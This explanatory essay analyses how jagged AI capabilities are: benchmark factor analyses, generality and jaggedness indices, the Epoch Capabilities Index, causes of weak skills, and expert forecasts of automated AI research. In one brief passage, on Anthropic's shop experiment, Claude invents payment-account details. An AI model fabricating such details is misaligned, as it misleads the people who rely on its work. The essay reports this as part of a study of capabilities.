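Ceiling effects may also have contributed. Once all the leading models score above 90% on a benchmark, the remaining differences between them are small and partly due to chance, so they correlate less with differences on other benchmarks. A general factor can then seem to weaken even though the models' abilities are as closely linked as before.

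When Krakauer put the models from all four periods together, the share never fell below 90%. This is mostly because models from 2025 are better than models from 2020 at nearly everything, so a wide range of release dates raises all the correlations between tests. Epoch AI points out the same problem in its own comparison of benchmarks, where the median correlation was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind and 0.68 for benchmarks of different kinds, such as mathematics and coding.

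To allow for this, Krakauer subtracted from each model's score the score expected for its release date. The first component then accounted for 77% of the remaining variation on the five benchmarks, down from 90%. So a model that did well for its date on one benchmark usually did well for its date on the others. This is his best evidence for a general factor, because progress over time can't easily explain it. Differences in model size could explain it, since developers often release small and large models at about the same time.

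Krakauer then removed the general factor. Competition mathematics and doctoral-level science still had a strong positive correlation, as did school arithmetic and programming, but seven of the ten pairs of benchmarks had negative correlations. Removing the factor produces most of this negative correlation by itself, though Krakauer takes it as a sign of specialisation. When five tests have nearly equal weights, removing the first component is almost the same as subtracting each model's average. Each model's remaining scores must then add up to about zero, so a model that is above its own average on some tests has to be below it on others. This alone gives an average correlation of about −0.25, and Krakauer found −0.24. The two strong positive correlations are more interesting because subtracting the average doesn't produce them.

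### Why a strong factor doesn't mean an even profile

In the table of three models, the two tests are perfectly correlated and the general factor accounts for all the variation in scores. If human experts average 40 on the first test and 90 on the second, the newest model, which scores 80 and 70, beats them by 40 points on the first and trails them by 20 on the second. The model is then jagged in the ordinary sense, but the general factor does not show this.

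The calculation first subtracts the models' average score on each test, so it makes no difference whether all the models do very well or very badly on a test, as long as the better ones are better by a consistent amount. The calculation doesn't use human scores.

A general factor is still useful for comparing models. If a fourth model's developer reports only a score of 65 on the first test, one can reasonably expect a score of about 55 on the second. But an employer can't infer from the general factor whether the best model is good enough at a particular task, because one ability can stay far below the human level for years even when all abilities improve together.

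### Generality as a property of one system

Spearman's method also can't measure how general an individual is. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) proposed a measure that can in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*. They call a system fully general if it can do every task up to some level of difficulty, whatever that level is. An assistant that can do every very simple task, but nothing harder, is fully general but not very capable.

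The calculation starts with a curve, ψ(h), which gives the share of tasks of difficulty h that the system gets right. Capability is the area under this curve:

capability = ∫ ψ(h) dh

The second quantity, M, gives more weight to successes on difficult tasks:

M = ∫ h × ψ(h) dh

Spread and generality follow from these two:

spread = √(2M − capability²)

generality = 1 ÷ spread

If a system does everything up to difficulty 5 and nothing harder, its capability is 5 and M is 12.5. The spread is then √(25 − 25) = 0, so generality is infinite. Moving some successes from easy tasks to hard ones increases M and therefore the spread. The table compares three invented systems on tasks with difficulties from 0 to 10:

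| System | Capability | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does everything up to difficulty 5 and nothing harder | 5 | 0 | Infinite |
| Does half of the tasks at every difficulty | 5 | 5 | 0.20 |
| Does nothing up to difficulty 5 and everything harder | 5 | 7.1 | 0.14 |

All three would have the same average score on a test with equal numbers of tasks at each difficulty. The second might be a specialist that can do any algebra problem but no translation. We can see this from its low generality even if nobody has sorted the tasks into algebra and translation. This is an advantage over counting kinds of task, which depends on where someone draws the boundaries between them.

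Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied the measure to puzzles in which the solver completes a series of letters. They rated the difficulty of each series by the length and running time of a program that could produce it, and compared 48 people with 12 computer systems. Two of the systems looked for regular steps through the alphabet. Both were very capable but less general than most of the people, because they failed on easy series with other patterns.

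Another of their tests shows how different this measure is from a general factor. When 496 people solved mazes of varying difficulty, no single factor accounted for more than about 12% of the variation, so the group had hardly any general factor. Yet some individuals had very high generality, because they solved nearly all the easier mazes and failed the harder ones.

The weak point is the measure of difficulty. Most people find multiplying 317 by 913 harder than following a ball under moving cups, but the reverse can easily be true for a computer program. If difficulty is defined by what people find hard, language models will look like specialists, and vice versa. Basing the difficulty of the letter puzzles on a property of the puzzle itself avoids this problem, but nobody has a comparable scale for legal advice or interior design. Even in the simple task of sorting flowers into three species,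 which program had the highest generality depended on which of two reasonable measures of difficulty the researchers used.

*On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) argues that researchers should evaluate generality and stop trying to measure intelligence. It points out that the models with higher scores on the ARC-AGI puzzles are not always the ones users prefer, which is a good reason not to treat one kind of puzzle as a measure of everything. But the paper first defines generality as average performance across tasks, and later argues that two systems with the same average can differ in the way that matters. The later argument is better, but it leaves the proposal just as dependent on a good measure of difficulty.

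### The jaggedness index

In January 2026, a Google DeepMind team proposed a measure that compares a model directly with people. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, begin by working out how many standard deviations a model is above or below the human average on each task:

z = (model's score − human average) ÷ human standard deviation

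They then clip z, so that anything above a limit C counts as C and anything below −C counts as −C. They suggest a limit of 3. Without one, a single task at which computers are thousands of times better than people would swamp everything else. The jaggedness index, J, is the standard deviation of the clipped values:

J = √(((z₁ − z̄)² + (z₂ − z̄)² + … + (z_N − z̄)²) ÷ N)

Here N is the number of tasks and z̄ is the average of the clipped values. J is 0 for any model that is above people by the same amount on every task, or below them by the same amount on every task.

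Morris and colleagues illustrate the method with two tasks, the AIME mathematics competition and the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, an earlier version of ARC-AGI-2. On the AIME, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2 out of 15, and people averaged 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5, so z = (13.2 − 6.24) ÷ 3.5 = 1.99. On the puzzles, the model scored 41%, and people averaged 64.2% with a standard deviation of 22.8, so z = −1.02.

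| Model | Mathematics (z) | Visual puzzles (z) | Average | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

With only two tasks, J is half the difference between their scores. Gemini 3 Pro improved on both tasks, but much more on the puzzles, where its predecessor was weak. It is therefore more capable and less jagged than its predecessor on these tasks. Morris and colleagues present this as an illustration and don't endorse the two benchmarks as a general test of jaggedness.

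Caution is needed because the result depends heavily on choices made before the calculation. The next table repeats the calculation with some invented changes. In the last two rows, the mathematics baseline is adults in general, assumed to average 0.5 out of 15 with a standard deviation of 1.

| Calculation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.50 | 0.91 |
| Mathematics counted as ten separate tasks with the same result | 0.87 | 0.52 |
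| A household robot task added, with z = −3 for both models | 2.05 | 2.19 |
| Limit of 2 instead of 3 | 1.50 | 0.76 |
| Adults in general as the mathematics baseline, limit of 3 | 2.01 | 1.26 |
| Adults in general as the mathematics baseline, no limit | 6.86 | 6.64 |

Adding the robot task reverses the conclusion. Gemini 3 Pro becomes the more jagged of the two models, because both do poorly on that task and Gemini 3 Pro does better overall on the others. Whether AI is becoming less jagged can therefore depend on whether the task list includes things it still can't do.

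The baseline matters because the original calculation uses a different one for each task. It compares the models with strong young mathematicians on the AIME and with people in general on the puzzles. Each choice is sensible for its task, but a model that matched both groups would count as perfectly smooth, even though almost nobody is both average at puzzles and good enough to enter the AIME.

Clipping can also hide very large differences. If a future system is more than three standard deviations above people on every task, its index will be 0, even if it is barely past the limit on one task and a thousand times better than anyone on another. On easy tasks, small differences can look large. Suppose people average 99% at recognising that a hidden object still exists, with a standard deviation of 1 point. A model that scores 96% gets −3, the same as a model that scores 0%.

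J is most useful for comparing models on a fixed list of tasks with a fixed baseline. Unlike an average, it can distinguish the two invented systems that both averaged the 60th percentile. If people's abilities are normally distributed, System A has a J of 0 and System B has a J of about 1.6.

### Epoch's index and what it leaves out

The best-known attempt to put all models on one scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). Benchmarks become too easy within a few years, so old and new models have often been tested on different ones. But if a third model has been tested on both an old benchmark and a new one, its results show how much harder the new one is. With enough of these overlaps, the method can compare models that have no benchmark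 in common.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α controls how quickly scores rise as capability increases. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. A computer estimates all of these numbers together from the published results. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a larger α, so a model whose capability rises from 140 to 150 should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

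The units are arbitrary. Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and no score corresponds to a human. The size of a step is also partly a convention. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where going from 85 to 100 isn't necessarily the same gain in intelligence as going from 115 to 130. The objection seems right. The index is good evidence that one model is ahead of another, but much weaker evidence that progress was twice as fast in one year as in the year before.

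The formula assumes that one number per model is enough. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* tested this by applying principal component analysis to the underlying scores. The first component accounted for about half of the variation, and every benchmark contributed positively to it. This share is much lower than Krakauer's 90%, as expected with a larger and more varied set of benchmarks. The estimate may still be slightly too high, because Epoch filled gaps in the table with the scores of similar models, which makes models look more alike than they are.

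The second component was only slightly larger than random numbers would produce. Models with a high value were good at using software and carrying out long tasks, and relatively poor at vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest were all Claude models and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch called the component "Claudiness".

Later results support the idea that models from different developers have different strengths. Epoch AI calculates separate indices for mathematics and software engineering by keeping each benchmark's difficulty fixed and using only a model's scores in the relevant field. Its *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that most generations of Claude did better at software engineering than their general index suggested. They did worse at mathematics, though the gap had shrunk to within a point for Opus 4.6 and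 4.7.

Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports an index of 166 for GPT-6 Astra overall, 170 for mathematics and 164 for software. Claude Fable 5.1 scored lower overall (164) but higher in software (167). Astra's six-point gap between mathematics and software is not trivial. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 166 and the same α as ARC-AGI, a model at 170 would be expected to score 70% and a model at 164 only 40%.

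These indices compare models with one another, so they can't detect a weakness that all models share. If every model is bad at following a ball under moving cups, the method rates a benchmark of that skill as difficult, and no model looks uneven. The separate indices also rise at the same overall pace by design, so, as Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* warns, they can't show whether models are improving faster at mathematics or at software.

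Adding people to a single scale would not solve this, because the formula assumes that a higher capability means a higher expected score on every benchmark. The experts average 40 on one test and 90 on the other, while the model scores 80 and 70, so any single number for each would get at least one of the two comparisons wrong. A single scale also leaves out work that the benchmarks don't cover. In Hong's test, the two models with the highest index were among those that fell short of Epoch's standard for an employee.

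Epoch AI offers two explanations for why one general factor accounts for so much of the variation in scores. A single underlying ability may help with everything, so improving it raises every score. Or there may be many unrelated abilities, and developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Epoch sees Claude's strengths and weaknesses as slight evidence for the second explanation, because Anthropic put a lot of effort into programming and its models did not become equally good at advanced mathematics.

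One could test this by giving models a task that no developer has trained them on and checking whether their scores follow the general factor. If they do, the first explanation becomes much more likely. Such a task is hard to find because outsiders don't know what was in a model's training data.

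## 2016 to 2026: why the gaps persist and what forecasters infer

Epoch AI's two explanations have different implications for AI's weak skills. If one underlying ability raises every score, improving it should eventually fix the weak skills too. If developers improve each ability separately, each weak skill needs its own fix, which depends on the cause of the weakness. Researchers have proposed three main causes: training data that leaves out how people think, a lack of automatic checks for many kinds of work, and missing abilities such as lasting memory.

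### What the training data leaves out

People write down results far more often than the thinking that led to them. A recipe, for example, seldom mentions the earlier versions the cook threw away. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) argues that AI is jagged largely because language models learn from such results. The title refers to mental functions that shape what people do but leave few traces in text, by analogy with the matter that astronomers can't see but infer from its pull on galaxies. These functions include metacognition, lifelong learning, common sense, emotional intelligence and cognitive flexibility, which is the ability to change approach when one isn't working.

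Mineault and colleagues asked three leading models of late 2025 for a web page where users could practise three checkmate-in-one chess puzzles. The models could write hundreds of lines of working code for a board with draggable pieces, but the chess positions were often impossible. In one, it was White's turn although Black was in check. A novice programmer might struggle with the draggable pieces but would try out the puzzles. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, had already loaded a chess library that could have detected the impossible positions, but it stuck to the same approach after repeated failures.

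Mineault and colleagues expected later models to get this task right. More broadly, they present evidence that AI does well at the functions researchers have recorded most. Large brain-imaging datasets mostly cover vision and language, and contain little on empathy or flexibility. Mineault and colleagues propose training models on three new kinds of data: the hidden steps in decision-making that psychologists infer using models, records of people's eye movements or of what they say when thinking aloud, and brain activity recorded during complicated tasks.

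The pattern in the imaging data doesn't show that brain recordings would help. Models became good at vision and language without them, and those two functions may be the easiest to study in both brains and machines. The proposal to record the steps people take as they work through a task is more convincing, because R1-Zero and its successors improved so much by writing out steps. Recording them would still be expensive for tasks like calming an angry customer.

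### What a program can check

In the 2025 talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Toner expects AI capabilities to remain uneven, partly because training with verifiable rewards suits only some kinds of work. One of Toner's examples is business strategy, which is hard to grade quickly because it may take years to find out whether a strategy worked. Another is planning a child's summer, where a parent has to fit together dates, prices, reviews and friends' plans. This is tiresome but not intellectually difficult, and there is no obvious way to score the result.

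Morris and colleagues suggest that this kind of training may make models more jagged, because it improves particular skills. R1-Zero is consistent with that, since it became excellent at competition mathematics but remained poor at everyday requests.

But GPT-3 was already very uneven in 2020, before developers trained language models this way. Some weaknesses have also persisted on tasks whose answers are easy to check. Toner points out that models from 2024 could answer about half of a set of doctoral-level science questions but struggled to tell whether two lines in a picture crossed once or twice. A short program could draw millions of such pictures and mark every answer. So an automatic check makes a skill easier to train, but developers also have to think the skill is worth training.

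### Missing abilities

Some weaknesses may come from the usual way of building models, which leaves their weights fixed after training. Genewein and colleagues report fairly broad agreement among researchers that this approach won't reach human-level AGI without additions. The additions they mention are much longer context, better working memory, robust decision-making in changing environments, and continual learning, in which a model keeps learning from its work after release.

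Continual learning would help with a job like that of Toner's colleague, who manages research grants at a university. The work involves using several awkward websites, recognising which official guidance is out of date, and knowing whom to phone for an exception. People learn this over months, and nobody could paste it all into a prompt, whereas a programmer's code is already text.

Memory doesn't account for every failure in ordinary work. Anthropic had Claude run a small shop in its office, where it set prices and took orders. When a customer offered $100 for drinks that cost $15, Claude only said it would consider the offer, which a new shopkeeper with no memory of the shop would have accepted. Claude also invented details for a payment account and sold metal cubes at a loss because it hadn't looked up what they cost.

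AI systems may also lack the ability to recover from mistakes. If errors are never corrected, as in the Tower of Hanoi calculation, the tasks a system completes 80% of the time are about 0.32 times as long as those it completes half the time. Using METR's data, Mineault and colleagues found a ratio of about 0.3 for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, but about 0.2 for leading models from GPT-4 to Anthropic's Mythos. The ratio for people is 0.04.

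The table shows what these ratios could mean for three systems that all complete half of their 16-hour tasks. It uses a Weibull curve, a standard formula for how failures build up over time.

| Ratio | Success on 1.6-hour tasks | On 16-hour tasks | On 160-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.32 (errors never corrected) | 93% | 50% | 0.1% |
| 0.2 (recent models) | 87% | 50% | 3% |
| 0.04 (people) | 73% | 50% | 21% |

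A lower ratio means success falls more slowly as tasks get longer. Mineault and colleagues think people achieve this by noticing and fixing their mistakes. They note that the 50% time horizon grew 240-fold between GPT-4 and Mythos, from 4 minutes to 16 hours, while the ratio hardly changed. They take this to mean that newer models make fewer mistakes per step but are no better at recovering from them.

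The ratio may partly reflect differences in which tasks people and models cannot do at all. Suppose someone lacks the expertise for half of the tasks at every length and does the others perfectly. Their success rate would be 50% for short and long tasks alike, even if they never corrected a mistake.

Each of the proposed causes fits many failures and has at least one that it explains badly:

| Proposed cause | What should help | A failure it explains badly |
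|---|---|---|
| Training data omits people's thinking | Recording how people work as well as what they produce | Illegal chess positions, since the web is full of chess rules and games |
| No automatic check | Reliable ways to mark open-ended work | Miscounting where two lines cross |
| No lasting memory | Models that keep learning after release | Hesitating over $100 for $15 drinks |

All three probably contribute. If so, fixing one of them will close some gaps and leave others.

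### Do stronger models have fewer gaps?

*LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 versions of 19 language models by asking them to list as many different, sensible ideas as they could for each of 155 scientific problems, such as how to detect a new force of nature. The stronger models were less consistent, producing a great many ideas for some problems and very few for others, while weak models produced few for all of them.

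The scoring would tend to widen the range as the average rises, even if progress didn't make models more uneven, because a model can't list fewer than zero ideas and there is no upper limit. The tested models, such as o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are also old by the standards of late 2026.

The more useful finding is that groups of models working together scored higher than any single model. The best models were strong in different sciences, so one could supply ideas that another lacked. Grouping models can make up for weaknesses that only some of them have, but not for a weakness they all share.

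### Will the gaps close?

Toner gives two more reasons to expect the unevenness to last. The first is that some AI systems face people who want to trick them. Nobody tries to trick the system a research group uses to analyse its own data, but customers, hackers and enemy armies all have reasons to trick the systems they face. KataGo's losses to the ring attack show how much a determined opponent can change the result. The second is that some work is physical, including some jobs that look like they could be done remotely. An experienced chemist can advise a colleague over a video call, but the advice depends on decades of building equipment and seeing it fail.

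Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind also expect the frontier to stay jagged. Genewein and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, list advantages computers have that grow with computing power. A model can read several books in seconds, run in many copies at once, and share what one copy learns with the others. These advantages could keep a model's capability profile jagged even after every weakness reaches human level, because its strengths would keep moving further ahead.

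The opposing case, which Morris and colleagues acknowledge, is that a capable enough learner will remove its own weaknesses:

1. An AI system learns to do AI research without human help.
2. It tests itself and finds out what it does badly.
3. It collects data or invents training methods to fix each weakness.
4. It repeats this until no skill lags behind.

This argument is more plausible because humans learn to plan events without millions of graded attempts. A learning method that can do this must therefore exist, and an automated researcher might find something equivalent. There is also a strong commercial reason to look for it. Genewein and colleagues expect tasks that still need people to become economic bottlenecks, which would increase the pressure to automate them.

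The weak point is the third step, because some lessons take time however fast the researcher thinks. It takes five years to learn how a five-year business strategy turned out, and robots may need a great deal of practice with real objects. Simulations can replace some of this experience, but only where someone knows enough to build an accurate one. The argument therefore gives good reason to think that AI can eventually overcome its weaknesses, but little reason to think it will overcome them all at about the same time. Toner agrees that AI may one day be better than people at most or all things, so the disagreement is mainly about the order in which abilities arrive and the years between them.

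### The arithmetic of the weakest step

Those years matter because one weak skill can make a job fail. Suppose a job has 20 steps, all of which must succeed. If an AI system succeeds at each step 95% of the time, it completes the job 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). A second system succeeds 99% of the time at 19 of the steps but only 20% of the time at the other. Its average is still 95%, but it completes the job only 17% of the time (0.99¹⁹ × 0.2).

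| System | Change | Jobs completed |
|---|---|---|
| Even: 95% on all 20 steps | None | 36% |
| | A person does one step without error | 38% |
| | Every step improves to 99% | 82% |
| Uneven: 99% on 19 steps, 20% on one | None | 17% |
| | The 19 strong steps become perfect | 20% |
| | A program checks the weak step and allows ten tries | 74% |
| | A person does the weak step without error | 83% |

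Perfecting the steps the uneven system already does well hardly improves its success rate, but having a person do its weak step raises that rate from 17% to 83%. The even system gains almost nothing from the same help because none of its steps is much weaker than the others.

The figures support a guess by Morris and colleagues that very jagged systems will work alongside people, who fill in the gaps. Smoother systems, they suggest, may affect few jobs at first and then replace workers quickly once they are good and cheap enough. In the example, an improvement of only four percentage points per step takes the even system from failing at most jobs to completing most of them.

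The row with ten tries shows why automatic checks are so valuable. If a program can recognise a correct answer, a 20% chance of success on each attempt becomes 89% over ten independent attempts (1 − 0.8¹⁰). A system that searches for proofs can fail on most attempts and still find one, because Lean rejects the failures. There is no equivalent check on advice to a chief executive, and a system giving it may get only one try.

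The example assumes that every error is fatal and that the steps don't affect each other. Real jobs usually tolerate some errors. But the example also assumes that someone knows which step is weak, and the consultants who trusted GPT-4 on the brand problem didn't. Ten tries also won't help much if the weak step fails for the same reason every time.

### Human level everywhere means superhuman in many places

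The weakest skill also determines when an AI system reaches the human level at everything. Suppose that, on a common scale, a system is 20 points below the median adult at planning, equal at writing emails and 30 points above at translation, and that each skill improves by 10 points a year. Planning reaches the median after two years, when the system is 20 points above it at writing emails and 50 above it at translation.

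An AI system would be merely average at everything only if its strong skills stopped improving while its weak ones caught up. Genewein and colleagues therefore expect the first system that reaches the median human level across cognitive tasks to be superhuman at many of them already. Current models are well past the median adult at many things, and fixing their memory would not make them worse at mathematics.

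A forecast for "human-level AI" is thus a forecast of when the last skill will arrive. AI could transform mathematics years before it can manage a university's grants, and the date of AGI would not indicate when either happened.

### What AI researchers expected

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey of machine learning researchers. The respondents expected AI to outperform people at translation by 2024, high-school essays by 2026, truck driving by 2027, retail work by 2031, writing a bestseller by 2049 and surgery by 2053.

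Only the forecast dates for translation and essays have passed, and both forecasts look accurate or slightly too late. By 2023 large models could converse in dozens of languages, and Google DeepMind researchers rated the leading ones at least equal to the median skilled adult at writing short essays.

Researchers in a later survey predicted the order of tasks less accurately. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023. Respondents thought AI would more likely than not be able to build a complete payment website by 2028, which seems right, since an AI model has rewritten a 500,000-line software project. They also expected AI to be able to fold laundry within about ten years. They put proving publishable theorems much later, alongside wiring a house and performing surgery.

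Three years later, AI systems had proved several famous conjectures, while robots in real homes succeeded at only 12% of household tasks. The comparison with laundry is imperfect because the survey asked when a leading laboratory could build such a system within a year if it chose to, not when people would own one. But the respondents were clearly wrong about theorems. They seem to have judged theorems partly by how hard people find them, even though they knew about Moravec's paradox.

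### "All tasks" and "all occupations"

The survey answers also contain a large inconsistency. AI Impacts, the research organisation behind the surveys, asked some researchers when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers ("high-level machine intelligence"), and others when this would be true of every occupation ("full automation of labor"). Both questions are about feasibility, not adoption by employers. The table gives the year by which respondents collectively saw a 50% chance of each.

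| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or be close to it. Grace and colleagues don't know why the forecast dates for the two differ so much, but they suggest that the wording of the questions influenced the answers.

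The weakest-step example suggests a possible reason. Before the question about all occupations, respondents considered four particular jobs and then named one they thought would be among the last to be automated. That directs attention to the hardest case. Someone who hears "every task" may instead think of typical tasks and give a date by which AI will do most of them. Nobody has tested this explanation, but asking people to name the hardest task first would be an easy test.

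Another difference in wording had a large effect. Respondents who gave the year by which they saw a 50% chance of machines doing every task put that point 17 years away, while the answers of those who gave probabilities for particular years put it 34 years away. Because wording matters this much, the exact years deserve little weight. The 13-year drop between 2022 and 2023 is more informative because the two surveys used the same questions. It came after a year that included the launch of ChatGPT.

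People who follow AI forecasting closely expected much faster progress. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that participants in its 2025 forecasting exercise gave a median of 2030 for AI that beats people at every cognitive task. Their forecasts for 2025 benchmarks were also about right. But this target is easier to reach because it excludes physical tasks such as laundry, wiring and surgery. The participants also chose to join the exercise, so they probably took rapid progress more seriously than the average researcher. And forecasting one year's benchmarks well doesn't mean they can forecast when AI will beat people at every cognitive task, including those no benchmark covers.

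### The AI Futures Project's November update

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and rapidly become superintelligent. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 10 November 2026) concluded that something like this will probably happen on that schedule.

Their main milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, is the point at which an AI company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They all think this will likely arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks, and so be able to automate all white-collar work, before 2028. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most optimistic of them about speed, had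 put only a 50% chance on a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

They changed their minds mainly because of a METR report on Anthropic. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) ("Former OpenAI researcher revises his forecast"), METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It estimated that the models' combined benchmark score had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, at about 29 points a year instead of 15. METR guessed that AI itself was responsible for perhaps 80% of the recent acceleration. This gives a speed-up from AI of about 1.7:

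1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72

Three months earlier, the group's most aggressive model had given a speed-up that large less than a 4% chance by November.

Both inputs are uncertain. METR's 95% confidence interval for the 1.9 runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and other assumptions about how hard the test questions are give values from 1.1 to 2.9. At 1.1, the speed-up from AI would be only 1.08. METR described the 80% as a guess. It also concluded that growth in computing power couldn't explain the acceleration, but the public version of its report omits the supporting evidence.

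Lifland and colleagues used several methods to turn the estimate into a date:

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Their existing model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7 speed-up | February 2027 |
| Extending the trend in research taste, the skill of choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | Late 2027 |
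| Extending how much faster staff say AI makes them | Mid-2028 |

The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it seems because the methods share inputs. The first two use the recent acceleration, and the last two use information from AI companies about their own work. If Anthropic's progress has been unusual, or if its staff overestimate how much AI helps them, several of the methods will be wrong together. The research-taste trend has some outside support from TasteVal, in which a Claude model chose experiments more efficiently than experts did.

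The group has openly reported a mixed record. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later revised to about 75%. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's middle estimate for automating programming from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knew what METR time horizon would be long enough to replace a company's programmers. Frequent revision is sensible when the evidence is changing quickly, but a forecast that moves by more than a year in three months may easily move again.

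### The view that open-ended work is different

On the same day, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) took a very different position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call AI a transformative technology, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they see a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. When they had leading agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers.

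This matters for METR's estimate because the benchmark score behind it comes mostly from tests with clear goals and checkable results. When that score rises faster, models are improving faster at such tests, but not necessarily at deciding what to investigate, which may be the weakest step in research.

A simplified calculation shows how much research could speed up without that step. If AI cut 41% of research time to zero and the rest of the work took as long as before, research would go 1 ÷ 0.59 ≈ 1.7 times as fast. Further progress on the automated part would add nothing. Real research isn't a single queue of tasks, and METR's estimate doesn't show how much of the work AI has automated, but with a speed-up of 1.7, people could still be doing everything that requires judgement.

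Lifland and colleagues can reasonably reply that, under their definition, a superhuman AI researcher only has to be more useful overall than a human team without AI. It could choose worse experiments than the best people do and make up for it by running far more of them, much as Deep Blue made up for its lack of intuition by searching. How far this works depends on computing power, because large experiments need so much of it that nobody can run them all.

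Kapoor and colleagues also disagree about what would follow. They think the speed of AI's effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on AI's capability. AI may find promising drugs quickly, for instance, but clinical trials take years. They ask how regulators could make testing faster without making it less safe. Two of them had already made this argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), which compares AI to electricity and the internet.

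The two groups could therefore both be partly right. A company might replace its researchers with AI in 2027 while hospitals, courts and schools changed slowly for years afterwards. They disagree about whether rapid progress on checkable tasks will soon carry over to tasks that are harder to check. The rejected papers are the more direct evidence about research itself, but they describe the agents of mid-2026, and weaknesses have sometimes disappeared within months, as they did on ARC-AGI-3. A superhuman AI researcher in 2027 seems a serious possibility, but calling it "likely" relies heavily on one estimate from one company. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their test regularly with newer models. The first papers that expert reviewers accept would be better evidence for the 2027 forecast than another rise in benchmark scores.
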